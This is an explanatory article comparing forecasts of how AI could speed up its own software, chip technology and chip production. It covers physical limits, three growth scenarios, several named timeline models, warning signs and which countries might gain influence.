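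All these figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so Forethought says the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower. The 90% is also the chance that progress accelerates *eventually*. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that robots can do all the work of chip production by 2040, and a 70% chance that governments and voters then let them. The chance of an accelerating full-stack explosion from that point is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%.

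### How far each loop could go

A loop with more room for growth can accelerate for longer. For chip technology and production, the estimates of this room start from physical limits. Today's type of chip allows about two of the six orders of magnitude estimated for chip technology, and the rest would require getting close to Landauer's limit. Production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if solar collectors in space caught all of the sun's output.

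GATE caps computing at 2 × 10^38 calculations a year, based on the heat that the planet can shed. It gets this figure by multiplying the best efficiency possible with today's type of chip by 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth each year. Data centres drawing 50 gigawatts at 10^13 calculations per joule perform about 1.6 × 10^31 calculations a year, so the cap leaves room for roughly a ten-million-fold increase. Forethought reaches the same total, with two orders of magnitude from chips and five from production. Both use Epoch AI's estimate of how efficient such chips can become, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

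The software figure is much less certain. Forethought supposes that AI first matches top human experts after a training run of 10^29 calculations, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would then yield a gain of five orders of magnitude. The other seven come from improving on the brain, with what Forethought calls very wide uncertainty. James Tillman, a researcher there, doubts one estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain, according to the summary of a November 2026 Forethought podcast. That estimate extrapolates a formula fitted to language models to the point where the ideal learner has a brain the size of a honeybee's and studies for a million years.

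Forethought also estimates how much capability this room for growth could add. If the recent relationship between growth and capability holds, software could add about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, chip technology another two, and chip production another two to five. That relationship is based on a handful of models, so extending it over 20 orders of magnitude is a guess.

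Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Forethought thinks it could conceivably double about every day eventually, which would be about 100 times as fast. Developers can already test some improvements to a finished model within a day, but there is no comparable example for chips.

### Three ways it could unfold

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

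- **Gradual.** Software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate without automated factories. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually reaches doubling times of months or less.
- **Bumpy.** Software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Hardware-driven growth follows later, slowly at first.
- **Rapid.** Software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that hardware takes over before software slows down.

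The rapid scenario requires hardware delays to shrink drastically in about the time a fab now takes to process a few batches of wafers. Nothing in the record of fabs, mines or power stations suggests this will happen. But the estimates from those industries assume AI that does today's cognitive work faster. After a millionfold improvement in software, AI might find production methods that nobody has considered. Unless it does, a gap between the software and hardware phases seems more likely, as in the bumpy scenario.

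### How other forecasts treat chips and energy

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to include both software and hardware research. According to the AI Futures Project, it divided this research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. In the model, AI could therefore speed up chip research well before it could do all of it. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updated versions moved the date about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, without any change in how much AI helps with chips.

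GATE models the whole economy. Investment buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, the input to chip research is money, so AI speeds up that research mainly by making the economy richer. Better chip technology improves only newly bought chips, while better software improves every chip in use.

*GATE* does not make buyers wait for fabs. It notes that construction takes 1.6–2.2 years and represents the difficulty as a rising price:

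cost of expansion = [(1 + ag)^χ − 1] / (χa)

Here g is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a scales the difficulty, and χ (chi) determines how steeply costs rise. The cost is a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at current prices. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, doubling the world's compute within a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and quadrupling it costs seven times the normal price. The formula implies that a rich enough economy can always expand faster by paying more, though the shortage of cleanroom space at TSMC suggests that this won't hold for at least the first two years. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. The date moves earlier if users assume that AI makes expansion cheaper, and later if they assume that costs rise more steeply.

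METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI does not help make hardware and that compute keeps growing at its present rate. The model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. That date would be later if compute growth slowed to 1.7-fold because AI had taken all the wafers it could. The model suggests that ordinary hardware growth, without any help from AI, might be enough for very powerful AI in the 2030s.

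The AI Futures Model focuses on software research. It tracks how well AI writes code and its *research taste*, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The supply of compute grows along an assumed path, and the model omits automated chip research, chip production and economic growth. In the December 2025 version, research taste alone did not produce acceleration in the median case, where each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

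Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, adjusted its forecasts by hand to account for AI's effect on hardware, which the model leaves out. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of AI that can do all of a company's coding. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI might by then be speeding up chips and the wider economy. He thought this might make a substantial difference within a year, but he raised the chance of superintelligence within one year only from 26% to 30%. A year is enough to bring new chip designs into existing fabs or to speed up the machines inside them, but not to build new fabs. Lifland's adjustments are among the few explicit estimates of how faster hardware would change a forecast, and they rest entirely on his judgement.

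The group's dates have since moved much closer. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for fully automated coding between November 2027 and January 2030. It also added a delay to the model, so that new software could be used only after a training run, which lowered the chance of a very fast explosion. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice the historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's own contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

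Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Whether AI can speed up chip production makes almost no difference to those dates, because a fab begun in November 2026 would reach full production only around May 2031 at today's pace. Faster chip production would greatly affect what happens afterwards if the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software then weakens.

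Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagrees mainly about software. In Dwarkesh Patel's November debate, he gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, a fixed pool of compute and data would support a feedback loop lasting many orders of magnitude. He thinks there is too little evidence for a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil too seems to expect it sooner than he once did.

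Erdil's date leaves time to build about three fabs one after another, at 54 months each. If AI cut construction time to 30 months, there would be time for more than five. If he is right about software, faster hardware could bring full automation forward by years, while a long shortage of fabs or power could delay it well past 2040. He also expects that next year AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, though that is still far from running a chip supply chain.

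| Forecast | Can AI speed up chips and energy? | Median date | If AI sped up hardware more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Yes, by taking over chip research | AGI in 2040, or around 2030 with newer data | Earlier |
| GATE | Yes, through investment, at steeply rising cost | AGI in 2034 | Earlier |
| METR | No, compute follows its trend | Over 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 | Earlier, if within about five years |
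| AI Futures Project | Not in the model; Lifland allows for an effect after about a year | AI as good as the best AI researchers in 2027 | Hardly any change before 2028, faster progress afterwards |
| Erdil | He mainly doubts rapid progress on fixed compute | Full automation in 2040 | Possibly years earlier |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 exists because the forecasters are predicting different achievements. Full automation requires robots, but replacing AI researchers does not. Electricity also gets little separate treatment, and neither GATE nor the AI Futures Model includes a five-year wait for a gas turbine. GATE caps the heat from computing, and the AI Futures Model represents power shortages only as slower growth in compute.

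### Warning time and who gains influence

If software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion, the chips it needs are already in data centres or on order. Outsiders might see little warning, because the early signs, such as faster research and larger gains from each experiment, would appear inside a few AI companies. Forethought notes that these companies also hold the data needed to determine how strong the software loop is, and argues for making it public. The time available to respond might be the length of a few training runs, each about three months.

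If progress needs new hardware, companies would have to order fabs, turbines and EUV machines one to five years ahead. These orders are hard to hide, so governments could count them and would have time to negotiate rules. Lead times also determine whether industrial policy matters. A fab subsidy approved in 2027 adds chips from about 2031, which is too late to affect a software explosion in 2027 or 2028 but early enough to make a difference if Erdil's forecast is right.

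Orders are an imperfect warning sign, though, because ASML and TSMC are already expanding to meet ordinary demand for chips, and orders driven by an intelligence explosion would look the same. A long wait for hardware could even make later progress more sudden, since new software could use all the available compute at once. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast that if AGI takes longer, progress after it should be extremely fast, because so much compute will have accumulated by then.

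Which inputs AI improves also determines who gains influence. In a software explosion, Forethought expects power to go to whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. One country or even one company could pull far ahead. If chip technology has to improve too, the leader would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and those countries' governments would gain leverage. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, to owners of mines, power stations and construction firms. Forethought thinks it would favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which are willing and able to expand industry quickly, and perhaps authoritarian states in general.

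China's advantage there depends on how much of its industrial base can go to advanced chips. Without EUV machines, China would have trouble turning new factories into leading-edge compute, and ASML's monopoly on those machines gives the Netherlands far more influence than its industrial output would suggest. A full-stack explosion would also give local opponents more power, because it would need thousands of new sites and many of the communities there would have to agree. Voters who refuse a new data centre cannot stop software research on chips that are already running.
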